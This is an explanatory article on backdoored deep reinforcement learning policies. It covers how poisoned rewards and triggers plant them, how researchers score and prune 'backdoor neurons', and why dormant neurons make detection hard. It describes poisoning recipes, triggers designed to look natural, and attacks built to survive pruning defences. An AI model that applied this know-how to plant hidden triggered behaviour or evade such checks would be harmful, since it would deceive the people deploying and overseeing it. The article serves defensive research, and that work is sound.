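# Backdoored neurons in deep reinforcement learning networks: how they are located and what their activations look like

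## What a backdoored policy is and what counts as a backdoor neuron

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to make a series of decisions by trial and error. Such networks play video games, control simulated robots and assign jobs to servers. A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a second behaviour that an attacker hides in the network. The network does its ordinary job until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input, and then it acts as the attacker chose. Researchers first demonstrated backdoors in image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, and around 2019 they began to build them into reinforcement learning agents. Anyone who downloads a trained network, or pays someone else to train one, risks getting a backdoor with it. Ordinary performance tests will not reveal the backdoor, because they do not include the trigger. Researchers therefore look inside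 the network, because if a few neurons carry the backdoor, a defender might find them and monitor or remove them.

### How the backdoor gets in

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its environment, chooses an action and gets a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. In the Atari game Breakout, the observation is an image of the screen, the actions move a paddle, and the agent earns points by knocking tiles out of a wall with a ball. The policy network, or actor, turns each observation into a probability for each action. Many training methods add a value network, or critic, which estimates how much reward the agent will collect from the current state onwards. Training makes an action more likely if it brings more reward than the critic estimated (a positive advantage) and less likely if it brings less.

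Both networks consist of layers of neurons. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) gives the usual formula for a neuron's activation, h = σ(w·x + b), where x stands for the outputs of the previous layer, w for the neuron's weights, b for a constant and σ for a nonlinear function. A common choice of σ, the ReLU, turns every negative number into zero, so a neuron can output exactly zero. The activation changes with every observation, while w and b stay fixed after training.

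Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, planted a backdoor by altering only what passed between the agent and the environment, without changing the architecture or the learning algorithm. At regular intervals during training, they added a 3×3 patch to the upper left corner of the screen image. On half of the steps with the patch, they forced the agent to take a target action and set the reward to +1, and on the other half they forced a different action and set the reward to −1.

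If every action on a stamped screen earned +1, the critic would learn to expect that reward, and the target action would bring no more than the critic's estimate. Punishing other actions with −1 keeps the expected immediate reward near zero, so the target action always beats it. A weaker version of the attack leaves the agent's actions unchanged and gives +1 when the agent chooses the target action and −1 when it chooses any other.

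Stamping the patch on 20,000 of 80 million training steps, or 0.025 per cent, was enough to implant the backdoor. Across six Atari games, the targeted policies took the target action on 99 to 100 per cent of triggered steps. In Breakout, with the patch on every screen, a policy from the stronger attack lost a life after 24 steps on average, compared with 723 for a clean policy. Without the patch, the backdoored policy lasted 660 steps and the clean one 613. Kiourti and colleagues also required that the patch leave a clean policy's performance roughly unchanged, which distinguishes a backdoor from ordinary fragility.

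The altered rewards also train the critic. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a method for finding and removing backdoors, uses the critic's inflated estimates to search for the unknown trigger. After training, only the actor picks actions, so the attack depends on the actor's neurons.

Attackers can also insert a backdoor after an agent has been trained. *Angel or Demon* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who downloads a trained agent, trains it further on altered records of states, actions and rewards, and republishes it. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs no training data and directly edits one neuron per layer.

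Papers define a backdoored policy in much the same way, however the backdoor was inserted. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a policy whose action probabilities are close to those of a clean policy when the trigger is absent, and close to the behaviour the attacker wants when it is present. That behaviour can be a single target action or, as in *PolicyGuard* (2026), a whole policy for losing the game.

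### What a trigger can be

For a trigger laid over the observation, several of these papers share one formula:

s′ = (1 − m) ∘ s + m ∘ Δ

Here s is the original observation, an array of pixel values or sensor readings, and s′ is what the network receives. The mask m has the same shape as s, with 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere. Δ holds the values to write there, and ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. For example, if three pixels have values (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), the mask is (1, 0, 0) and Δ is white, (1, 1, 1), then the first term is (0, 0.5, 0.9), the second is (1, 0, 0), and the network receives their sum, (1, 0.5, 0.9). In TrojDRL the mask covers nine pixels and Δ is a shade that stands out against the background.

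The game itself never draws a fixed square patch like this in that corner. Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, studied triggers that can occur naturally. They write Ω for the set of observations that the environment can produce, and call patterns outside Ω simple triggers and patterns inside it in-distribution triggers. In one of their examples, a Breakout agent reads numbers instead of pixels, and the trigger is one exact combination of ball speed, direction and position. They also built a working trigger from a cross of lava squares in a grid world.

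Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, use the term "in-distribution" more loosely. Their Breakout trigger is a missing tile that leaves a gap the game's mechanics would not produce. Under a strict reading of the 2021 definition, this is a simple trigger, but everything in it looks like ordinary Breakout, and it got past a filter that had removed the corner patch. In practice, then, "in-distribution" covers any trigger made of the environment's own elements in a combination that occurs naturally very rarely or never.

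Other triggers span several observations. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked a policy that assigns computing jobs to virtual machines, and hid the trigger in the relations between successive readings. In their example, the readings 0.42, 0.47, 0.05 and 0.17 activate the backdoor, though none is suspicious alone. The second is no lower than the first, the third is more than 0.4 below the second, and the fourth is more than 0.1 above the third and within 0.35 of the second. During training, the attackers replaced the reward r with 1 − r for a chosen number of steps after the pattern, so the policy makes bad decisions only for a limited time.

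The trigger can also be another player's behaviour. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, used pairs of simulated bodies competing in races and wrestling matches, and their trigger was the opponent standing still for a while. They first trained a policy to lose as fast as possible, then trained one network to imitate recorded games in which a winning policy plays normally and the losing policy takes over after the trigger. In a race between humanoid bodies, the trigger cut the victim's winning rate from 47.1 to 9.9 per cent, though nearly seven in ten triggered races ended in a tie.

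A policy needs memory to react to a sequence or to keep failing after the opponent starts moving again. Both Yu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used an LSTM, a layer that carries information from one step to the next. An activation in an LSTM policy therefore reflects earlier observations as well as the current one. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) formally avoids the need for memory by including in the state whether the backdoor has been triggered, but a network that receives only the current observation doesn't have that information.

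### Three meanings of "backdoor neuron"

The term "backdoor neuron" comes from work on image classifiers. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) used it for neurons in a face recognition network that are nearly inactive on clean images but become active on triggered ones. The paper's defence removes the least active neurons until accuracy begins to fall. In all three networks tested, the backdoor stopped working once enough neurons had been removed. The defence selects neurons by their low activity on clean inputs, which a defender can measure without knowing the trigger.

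A second definition counts a neuron as a backdoor neuron if the trigger changes its activation, even if the neuron is also active on clean data. Applying this definition requires the trigger or a good reconstruction of it. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) treats the difference between a neuron's activations on clean and on triggered data as the standard that other methods try to approximate. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (2019) states that defences of this kind assume the backdoor works through large changes in activation.

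Finally, a backdoor neuron can be one that the malicious behaviour depends on. In *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation*, Li, Yu and Yi (2024) ablated, or switched off, the units of an image classifier one at a time and measured how much worse the network became at giving the attacker's answer to triggered images.

A made-up example shows how much the three can differ. Suppose four neurons contribute to the score of the target action, each by its activation times its weight. The policy takes that action whenever its score exceeds 15, the score of the best alternative.

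| Neuron | Activation without trigger | Activation with trigger | Weight | Responds to trigger | Silent without it | Needed for the target action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 0 | yes | yes | no |
| B | 3 | 6 | 2 | yes | no | yes |
| C | 4 | 4 | 2 | no | no | yes |
| D | 0 | 0 | 2 | no | yes | no |

Without the trigger, the score is 14 and the policy behaves normally. With the trigger, the score rises to 20. Ablating B or C then brings it below 15, while ablating A or D changes nothing. Neuron A detects the trigger perfectly, but ablating it does not repair the policy. Neuron C is necessary for the target action, but its contribution is constant and carries no information about the trigger. Only B both responds to the trigger and helps cause the action, which is what "backdoor neuron" should mean. A and B are trigger-responsive neurons, and A and D are dormant neurons. In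 a deep network, B would be part of a backdoor pathway that runs from the observation to the target action.

Real networks contain these mixed kinds of neurons. In a ResNet-18 image classifier, Li and colleagues found units whose removal damaged both the backdoor and the normal task, so those units must have been active on clean images. They also warn that the effects of removing several units do not add up. If two neurons can each do the same job alone, ablating them one at a time will make both look unnecessary.

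Low activity did not identify backdoor neurons in *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* (2019), which concerns networks that flag malicious internet traffic. Deleting the least active neurons, whether in the first layer, the last layer or all layers, did not remove the backdoor at all, and deleting many of them lowered accuracy on normal traffic.

A unit can respond to a trigger without causing the backdoored behavior, and the clearest evidence for this comes from language models. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied models in which a few Latin words trigger a switch from English to French or German. It examined "features", which are directions in activation space extracted by a second network, so the result applies to single neurons only by analogy. At one layer of the larger model, the best feature for detecting the French trigger and the best for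 the German one both had an F1 score of 0.946 out of 1. Ablating the candidate features lowered the rate of French continuations by 0.38 but the rate of German ones by only 0.02.

Reinforcement learning adds two reasons why the three meanings of "backdoor neuron" may not coincide. First, the actor and the critic often share their first layers, as they do in the Atari networks of Ashcraft and Karra, so a shared neuron could respond to the trigger but affect only the critic's estimate. Second, the target action is usually also a good move in some situations, so a neuron that moves the paddle left when the trigger appears may do the same without it. Kiourti and colleagues saw signs of this in Breakout, where their policy appeared to choose the target action for more than one reason even on clean screens. Chen and colleagues describe a backdoor as a shortcut from trigger to action and say that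 only the shortcut's neurons become active when the trigger appears. This description treats the three meanings as one, but whether they coincide in a given policy has to be tested by experiment.

### The changed-states problem

The comparison is simple for an image classifier. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) stamps the trigger on copies of a set of pictures and takes the difference between the average activations for the originals and the copies. The pictures are otherwise identical, so the trigger accounts for the whole difference.

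In a game, no such pairing exists after the first wrong move. Suppose the patch appears in Breakout at step 100 and the paddle goes left when it should have gone right. At step 101 the paddle is somewhere else, and by step 120 the ball may be lost. Neurons that track the paddle and the ball now have different activations, even if the patch vanished at step 101. Chen and colleagues explain that a patch of this kind alters only what the agent perceives. The game continues from the true state, so the trigger can affect the next state only through the action. In the two-player games that Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) examined in *PolicyCleanse*, the triggered agent's total reward fell noticeably only after several steps, which leaves plenty of time for the two courses of play to diverge.

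Averages over whole episodes therefore mix the response to the trigger with the effects of the agent going to different places afterwards. The appendix to the 2024 paper by Vyas and colleagues compares triggered and untriggered episodes in this way. It also compares only the moments when the trigger is in view with moments when the agent's goal is in view. This second comparison removes much of the effect of where the agent went, but the two scenes still differ in more than the trigger.

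When the trigger is a patch, an experimenter can save observations from a clean episode, apply the mask formula to copies of them, and run both versions through the network without letting the game continue. For an LSTM policy, both observations in each pair also need the same preceding history. When the trigger is an opponent's behaviour, such as standing still, there is no mask to apply because the behaviour changes the physical game. The nearest substitute is to restart the game twice from one saved state, with and without the trigger, and compare activations only until the victim's actions first differ. Even a perfectly matched pair needs a control, because neurons in a clean policy will also respond to a white square that suddenly appears on the screen.

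## How a suspect neuron is scored

Matched observations with and without the trigger give an experimenter two lists of activations for each neuron. A score reduces the two lists to one number, so that the experimenter can rank the neurons from most to least suspect. The choice of score matters because a neuron ranked first by one score can be ranked last by another. Most of the scores come from work on image classifiers.

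### Origins in image classifiers

The idea that a backdoor can depend on a few identifiable neurons came from an attack described in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018). The attacker takes a trained network, such as one that recognises faces, and chooses a neuron in a middle layer, so the attacker knows where the backdoor will be. The attacker then computes a trigger that strongly excites this neuron and retrains the later layers so that exciting it produces the attacker's chosen answer.

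They had also tried the reverse, starting with an arbitrary logo and looking for the neurons that responded to it. They stamped the logo on images, kept the neurons whose activation changed by more than a threshold on most of the images, and strengthened those neurons' connections to the output. The attempt failed, with an accuracy of 65 per cent on ordinary faces and 64 per cent on stamped ones. Many neurons responded to the logo, and none stood out. This was an early use of the activation difference as a score, but the network had not yet learned the logo as a trigger, so the failure is weak evidence about networks that have.

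*Fine-Pruning*, from the same year, turned the idea into a defence by pruning neurons in order of their average activation on clean images, lowest first. Pruning goes through three phases. The first neurons removed are inactive on both clean and triggered images, so nothing changes. The next respond to the trigger but not to clean images, and removing them sharply reduces the attack success rate. After that, the defender starts removing neurons that the network needs to process clean images.

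In the three networks tested, the attack success rate collapsed only after 68 to 82 per cent of the neurons in the last convolutional layer had been removed. When removal stopped once accuracy had fallen by more than 4 per cent, the attack success rate dropped from 99 to 0 per cent for faces, from 77 to 13 per cent for speech and from 98 to 35 per cent for traffic signs. The backdoor neurons were therefore a minority of the quiet neurons.

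An attacker who expects this rule can train a network to evade it. The same researchers trained networks in which the backdoor used neurons that clean inputs also activate, while the quiet neurons served as decoys. In the face network, the backdoor then survived pruning until clean accuracy had fallen below 23 per cent. In the speech network, reducing the attack's success rate to 13 per cent lowered accuracy by 55 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the original attack. The researchers also pointed out that a backdoor can suppress normally active neurons or depend on how strongly a neuron fires, so it need not activate silent ones.

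They therefore followed the pruning with a short round of retraining on clean images. Retraining alone tends to leave silent backdoor neurons unchanged, because training changes only the weights of neurons that some input activates. Shared neurons respond to clean images, so retraining can change them. Together, pruning and retraining cut the success rate of the attacker who anticipated pruning to zero for faces and speech and to 37 per cent for traffic signs.

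*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) ranks the neurons in a classifier's second-to-last layer by how much the trigger changes their activations. For each answer the classifier can give, the method first searches for the smallest patch that forces that answer on any image. An unusually small patch suggests a backdoor and is used as the restored trigger. In a traffic sign network, the top 1 per cent of neurons had an average activation of 43 on clean images, 270 with the restored trigger and 304 with the real one.

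When Wang, Yao and colleagues kept only the top-ranked 1 per cent of neurons in the layer and set the rest to zero, the attack still worked. Yet they had to prune about 30 per cent of the neurons to remove the backdoor from the traffic sign network. They attribute the gap to redundancy, since lower-ranked neurons can also carry the trigger's signal. Setting 99 per cent of the layer to zero also removes most of the evidence for the correct answer, which leaves the remaining neurons little to outweigh. A small group of neurons can therefore be enough to produce the malicious answer even if other groups can produce it too.

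The size of the group also depended on the layer. In the last convolutional layer, pruning at most 8 per cent of the neurons cut the attack's success rate to below 1 per cent in all four networks with this kind of backdoor, and accuracy fell by less than 0.8 per cent. The quality of such a ranking also depends on how well the restored trigger matches the real one. In a face network with a backdoor of the 2018 kind, built around chosen neurons, pruning 30 per cent of the neurons cut the restored trigger's success rate to 10.1 per cent, but the real trigger still worked on 87.3 per cent of images.

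Later pruning methods mostly stopped scoring neurons by how quiet they are. *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Jiang and Yi, 2024) compared several of them with Fine-Pruning on ten attacks against a ResNet-18 image classifier, giving nearly all the defences 1 per cent of the clean training data. After Fine-Pruning, the attacks still succeeded 60 per cent of the time on average. After four later methods, including the paper's own, the average was between 4 and 21 per cent. Depending on the method, these look for neurons that are unusually sensitive to changes in their weights or inputs, that stand out once the network has unlearned its normal task, or that have weights too large for what they contribute. None of the four is reliable against every attack, and one attack that hides its trigger in complex image features still succeeded 20 to 59 per cent of the time.

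### The scores and their formulas

Neuron i has activation hᵢ(s) on observation s. Its mean activation is μᵢ over clean observations and μ′ᵢ over triggered ones, and sdᵢ is the standard deviation of its clean activations.

**Activation under the trigger** is simply μ′ᵢ. It takes no account of whether the neuron was just as active before.

**The difference of means**, μ′ᵢ − μᵢ, corrects for that. It is negative for a neuron whose activation the trigger lowers, so sorting from highest to lowest puts such a neuron near the bottom. Sorting by absolute value instead ranks neurons by how much their mean activation changes, whether it rises or falls.

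**The standardised difference** is (μ′ᵢ − μᵢ) / sdᵢ. A rise of 0.8 is unusual for a neuron that varies by 0.1 from one screen to the next, but not for one that varies by 0.8. The measure works poorly for nearly silent neurons, because their standard deviation is close to zero and even a trivial response gets a very large score. If a neuron is always silent on clean observations, the formula divides by zero. Adding a small constant to the denominator avoids this, but the constant affects how the quiet neurons rank.

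**The Mann-Whitney U statistic** uses only the order of the activations. That suits ReLU neurons, whose outputs are often a pile of zeros and a few large values. The experimenter compares every triggered activation with every clean one:

Uᵢ = (number of pairs in which the triggered activation is higher) + ½ × (number of ties)

Suppose a neuron's clean activations are 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, and its triggered ones are 0, 0.3 and 0.9. The triggered value is higher in only one of the nine pairs, 0.9 against 0.8, so U is 1. Dividing U by the number of pairs gives a score of 0.11. A score of 0.5 means no difference, 1 means every triggered activation is higher than every clean one, and 0 means every triggered activation is lower.

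U does not measure the size of a change in activation, so a neuron that goes from 0 to 0.001 every time the trigger appears gets a perfect 1. Using U for a significance test with a 5 per cent threshold will flag about 13 neurons in a layer of 256 by chance, even if the trigger affects none of them. The test also requires independent observations, but successive screens of a game are nearly identical.

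**The dormancy score** needs only clean observations. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a neuron's mean absolute activation divided by the average for its layer:

dormancyᵢ = E|hᵢ(s)| / ( (1/H) Σₖ E|hₖ(s)| )

E is the mean over the observations, H is the number of neurons in the layer, and the sum runs over all H neurons, so the scores in a layer average 1. (The paper's text says they sum to 1, which does not match its formula.) A neuron counts as dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ. Sokar and colleagues used τ = 0 to study dormancy and mostly 0.025 or 0.1 in their training experiments. Within one ReLU layer, this score ranks neurons in the same order as the Fine-Pruning rule, because dividing every neuron's mean activation by the same number does not change the order.

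**Outgoing weight size** requires no observations. In the last layer before the actions, it is the absolute value of wᵢ, the weight from neuron i to the target action. A defender who does not know the target action can combine the neuron's weights to all actions, for instance by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. In earlier layers, the outgoing weights lead to other neurons, so their size is harder to interpret.

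**The effect of ablation** is the only score in this list that tests causation directly. Li, Jiang and Yi measure it through the loss, a number that is higher the further a network's answers are from the desired ones. They remove a filter (a grid of weights that a convolutional layer slides across the image, and the unit that these methods prune) and record the change in loss:

clean loss change = loss on clean images without the filter − loss on clean images with it

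backdoor loss change = the same, on triggered images, with the attacker's answer as the desired one

For a policy, the natural counterpart is how much the target action's score falls on triggered observations when the experimenter sets hᵢ to zero. The experimenter can instead set the neuron to its clean mean μᵢ, which measures how much the malicious action depends on the neuron's change from that mean.

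Some of these scores also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged, but it doubles the neuron's activations and the first two scores. It also raises the neuron's dormancy score and halves its outgoing weight size. The standardised difference, U and the effect of ablation stay the same, which is a good reason to prefer them when the data allow.

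### Five neurons, eight rankings

A made-up layer of five ReLU neurons shows how far the scores can disagree. The neurons feed straight into the action scores.

| Neuron | Clean mean | Clean standard deviation | Triggered mean | Weight to target action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| E | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −1.5 |

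Multiplying each mean by its weight and adding the results gives the target action a score of −1.56 on clean observations and 2.61 on triggered ones. If the best alternative action always scores 2, the policy behaves normally without the trigger and takes the target action when the trigger is present.

U cannot be calculated from the means and standard deviations alone, so the values below assume that activations are roughly bell-shaped and vary equally with and without the trigger. Neuron B's activations cannot be bell-shaped because it must be inactive most of the time, but its value will still be close to 1 if its triggered activations stay near 1.5.

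| Score | Needs | A | B | C | D | E | Most suspect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation under the trigger | trigger | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.4 | A, C, B, E, D |
| Difference of means | clean data, trigger | 0.1 | 1.48 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | B, C and E tied, A, D |
| Standardised difference | clean data, trigger | 0.2 | 14.8 | 1.0 | undefined | −2.0 | B, E, C, A |
| U divided by number of pairs | clean data, trigger | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.08 | B, E, C, A, D |
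| Dormancy score, lowest first | clean data | 2.37 | 0.024 | 1.18 | 0 | 1.42 | D, B, C, E, A |
| Outgoing weight size | weights, target action | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | B, E, D, A, C |
| Fall in target score, neuron set to zero | trigger, target action | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | B, A, C and D tied, E |
| Fall in target score, neuron set to clean mean | clean data, trigger, target action | 0.01 | 2.96 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | B, E, A, C and D tied |

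The rankings by difference, standardised difference and U ignore the sign and go by the size of the change.

The simplest score ranks neurons by their activation under the trigger. Because it doesn't compare this with their activation on clean inputs, it usually favors neurons that are highly active with or without the trigger. Neuron A ranks first, for example, even though it is almost as active without the trigger and its contribution to the target action rises only from 0.20 to 0.21 when the trigger is present.

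Neuron B is a backdoor neuron of the kind first described in image classifiers, and it ranks first on every score that compares the two conditions. At a dormancy threshold of 0.025 or 0.1, however, both B and the dead neuron D count as dormant. At a threshold of zero, only D does, but a small sample could still make B look dead. With a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.1, B might output about 0.5 on one clean observation in 26 and zero on the rest, so ten observations would probably all be zeros.

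Neuron C responds to the trigger clearly enough to tie for second place under the difference of means. Pruning it would not help remove the backdoor because its weight to the target action is zero, but an alarm could still use C to detect the trigger.

Neuron E is easy to miss because it comes last when the signed differences are sorted from high to low. On clean observations it contributes −1.8 to the target action's score. The trigger reduces E's activation, which shrinks that contribution to −0.6 and raises the score by 1.2, more than a quarter of the total rise of 4.17. *Fine-Pruning* describes this kind of suppression. Ablating E to zero on triggered observations makes the problem worse, because it removes the remaining negative contribution and raises the target action's score to 3.21. On clean observations the same ablation raises the score by 1.8, which pushes a normally behaving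 policy towards the attacker's action. Restoring E to its clean mean on triggered observations lowers the target action's score to 1.41, below the alternative's 2, and the policy behaves normally again.

A backdoor neuron both responds to the trigger and helps cause the action. Two neurons in this layer, B and E, fit this definition, and only the last score in the table singles them out. In this layer, that score is the neuron's change in activation multiplied by its weight, wᵢ(μ′ᵢ − μᵢ), and the five values add up to the total rise. In layers further from the output, the effects pass through more nonlinear steps, so the values generally don't add up exactly.

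### Scoring without the trigger

Researchers who plant a backdoor have the trigger and can compute every measure in the table. A defender who has downloaded a policy usually has neither the trigger nor the target action, and can compute only the dormancy score, the combined size of the outgoing weights, and the effect of ablation on clean performance. To compute the other measures, the defender must first restore a trigger, as BIRD does before it chooses neurons to reset, and the restored trigger may not excite the same neurons as the real one.

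Li, Jiang and Yi combine two weak clues, a filter's weight size and its importance for normal accuracy. Training usually includes weight decay, which constantly pushes weights to shrink, so weights that do little end up small. In a clean network, a filter's weight size therefore roughly tracks its importance. Most backdoor filters had larger weights than clean filters of equal importance, presumably because part of their weight serves the backdoor. By testing how well the relationship between weight size and importance holds while the network unlearns its normal task, they identified backdoored classifiers with 98 per cent accuracy, compared with 51 per cent for Neural Cleanse.

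The method measures the weights inside each filter, but the same reasoning applies to outgoing weights in the five-neuron layer. Neuron B has the largest outgoing weight of the five, yet ablating it on clean observations changes the target score by only 0.04. This mismatch distinguishes B from D, whose weight is 0.5, without requiring a trigger. The test would fail if D had a large weight, which can easily happen in a policy trained without weight decay. It also misses E, because E matters on clean observations.

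### Why silence means little in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning agents can develop many quiet neurons without a backdoor. Pruning quiet neurons is therefore harder to justify, because the case for it assumes that a healthy network has few of them, or at least that the backdoor accounts for a good share. Sokar and colleagues counted dormant neurons while training agents with no backdoor. They used DQN, which learns to estimate the value of each action, to play Atari games, and SAC, which trains an actor and a critic, to control simulated bodies. The number of dormant neurons rose during training with both algorithms, and with SAC it rose in both the actor and the critic.

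In an image classifier trained in the usual way, the number of dormant neurons fell over time instead. When the experimenters shuffled the image labels every 20 passes through the data, the number rose, with a jump at each shuffle. This suggests that neurons go dormant because the training targets keep changing. A reinforcement learning agent has changing targets because it learns from its own estimates of future reward, which change as it learns. Dormant neurons still accumulated when the agent learned from a fixed set of recorded games, so new observations are not the main cause. When the experimenters also fixed the targets, there were fewer dormant neurons, which supports the explanation.

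Other common remedies made little difference. Replacing ReLU with leaky ReLU, which lets a small negative signal through, reduced the number of dormant neurons only slightly, and networks two or four times as wide had a similar percentage of them. Dormant neurons mostly stayed dormant, so Sokar and colleagues designed ReDo, a training method that periodically resets them.

Agents trained with PPO, another widely used actor-critic algorithm, also develop dormant neurons. *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that in a PPO agent for video streaming, a substantial share of the neurons in both the policy and the value network became dormant, and that the share kept growing as network conditions shifted. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) trained PPO agents through ten rounds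 of a grid game, changing the game between rounds. Agents with more dead units tended to have lost more of their ability to learn. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it is unclear whether dormant neurons cause this loss or merely accompany it. The answer hardly matters to a defender, because in either case a clean policy can develop many silent neurons during training.

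There is also no normal number of silent neurons to compare a suspect policy against. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, studied Atari agents whose first layers keep their random starting weights while the later layers learn. One clean agent finished at +18.8 in Pong, where the maximum is +21, with only 3 of the 64 neurons in its first trained layer still active. If an attacker had trained the agent to use one more neuron that is silent on ordinary screens, the defender would have had 62 candidates that the dormancy score could not tell apart.

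The cause was mainly the game's screen and had little to do with its difficulty. A Pong screen is mostly a bright, unchanging background, so the layer's inputs lie far from zero compared with how much they vary. Most neurons in such a layer start out either always on or always off, and the ones that are always off receive no training signal. When Norton subtracted the average screen from every screen, 59 to 63 neurons stayed alive in the same game, up from 3 to 6. These are small networks of an unusual design, and the numbers for ordinary agents will differ. Still, if preparing the screen differently can change the count this much, a high count of dead neurons is poor evidence of tampering.

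In newer architectures, low activation may not even mean that a neuron is idle. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations!*, name three features that undermine the dormancy score. In networks with parallel branches, the activation after the branches merge does not show what each branch contributed. With leaky ReLU and similar functions, a neuron with a value near zero can still be doing something. And normalisation layers rescale a whole layer's outputs, which loosens the link between a neuron's activation and its role. They propose a score of the same form that replaces each activation with a gradient, the rate at which the training loss changes with the neuron's output:

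Gᵢ = E‖∇L with respect to hᵢ‖ / (the layer's average of the same quantity)

In a simulated walking task, using activation to choose which neurons to reset often selected neurons that could still learn and missed others that could not. The gradient score was designed to find neurons that training can no longer improve, but a neuron can be in that state with or without a backdoor.

A defender who doesn't know which dormant neurons matter can remove them all. Sokar and colleagues pruned dormant neurons from DQN and SAC agents during training and saw no loss of performance. The same pruning would remove a backdoor if it depends on neurons like B. It would miss neurons like E, and any neuron that a careful attacker has made to serve both normal play and the backdoor, because these are active on clean observations. It could also remove useful neurons. Clean observations come from the policy's own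 play, which may rarely reach some parts of the game, so a neuron that is silent in every recorded episode may handle a level the agent has seldom seen. An ordinary performance test is unlikely to reveal the damage from deleting it.

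## What the activations look like when the trigger comes into view

Few researchers have published recordings of neurons inside a backdoored policy. The most complete set comes from Vyas and colleagues, who trained an agent to walk into lava whenever it sees a cross made of lava. They then recorded 256 of its neurons with the cross in view. The recordings show clear differences, but the cause of those differences is much harder to establish.

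### An agent that walks into lava

The environment is Parameterized LavaWorld, which Ashcraft and Karra adapted from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid puzzles. A river of lava with a single gap runs across a walled room. The agent must pass through the gap to reach a green goal square in the far corner, and stepping into lava ends the episode. Three more lava squares lie in a line elsewhere in the room. The positions of the river, the gap and the extra line change between episodes. The agent sees only seven squares forward and three to either side.

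The trigger appears when the extra line crosses the river to form a plus sign. The environment could produce this arrangement by itself, so the trigger is in-distribution even in the strict sense.

Vyas and colleagues trained the agent with PPO for 60 million frames, using a convolutional network and ten parallel copies of the environment. According to the fuller account in Vyas's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent normally earned +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the lava. When the cross appeared, it earned +1 for moving into the lava and −1 for moving towards the goal. The team also trained a benign agent that never received the altered rewards. In 1,000 episodes without the trigger, both agents reached the goal about 95 per cent of the time.

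Neither account gives the attack success rate, so it is unclear how often the cross sent the agent into the lava. Ashcraft and Karra's own agent, trained for 40 million frames, went to the trigger pattern in 94 of 100 episodes in which it saw the pattern, and reached the goal in 97 of 100 episodes without it. The later agent probably behaved similarly, but some of its recordings may come from episodes in which the backdoor failed.

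The thesis gives conflicting descriptions of the network and its training. One chapter matches the 2024 paper, while another gives 80 million steps, 32 parallel environments and hidden layers of 64 neurons. The project's public code, the Alan Turing Institute's *Neural Watchdog*, supports the first description. Its training command sets 60 million frames, and the saved model's name ends in "256_neurons".

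The team ran the backdoored agent for 1,000 episodes in which the goal came into view and 1,000 in which the trigger did, and recorded the activations at every step. They kept only the steps with the relevant object in view, which gave 3,682 samples for the goal and 3,219 for the trigger. Steps with both in view counted as trigger steps.

### A few large differences and many small ones

For each neuron, Vyas and colleagues took the average activation with the trigger in view and subtracted the average with the goal in view. This is the difference of means, with goal steps in place of clean observations. They plotted the 256 differences as a 16×16 heatmap, with red for positive and blue for negative, on a colour scale from about −10 to +7.5. Most squares are pale, but a few are strongly coloured.

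The caption describes red neurons as responding more strongly to the trigger and blue ones as responding more strongly to the goal. This holds only if activations are never negative, and in these recordings they often are. Neuron 26's values, for example, cluster around zero when the goal is in view and spread down towards −40 when the trigger is in view. Its difference is therefore negative, so it is coloured blue, even though it reacts strongly to the trigger and hardly at all to the goal. Some of the other blue neurons may also be responding mainly to the trigger, with activations far below zero.

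To look beyond the averages, the team plotted the full distribution of activations for twelve neurons in three groups, numbered in the thesis. The ranges below come from the plot axes, so they are approximate and cover both conditions.

| Group | Neuron and range of values | Goal steps compared with trigger steps |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly affected | 26 (−40 to 0), 168 (−5 to 25), 170 (0 to 35), 217 (0 to 30) | Tight cluster near zero for the goal, wide spread away from zero for the trigger, clearly different medians |
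| Slightly affected but statistically significant | 0 (−3 to 2), 37 (−1.5 to 1), 53 (−12 to 2), 239 (−6 to 4) | Similar medians, except for a larger shift in neuron 239, and a wider spread for the trigger |
| Not statistically significant | 52 (−2 to 8), 59 (−1.5 to 2.5), 136 (−1.5 to 1), 140 (−2 to 1.5) | Nearly identical medians, with a marginally wider spread for the trigger |

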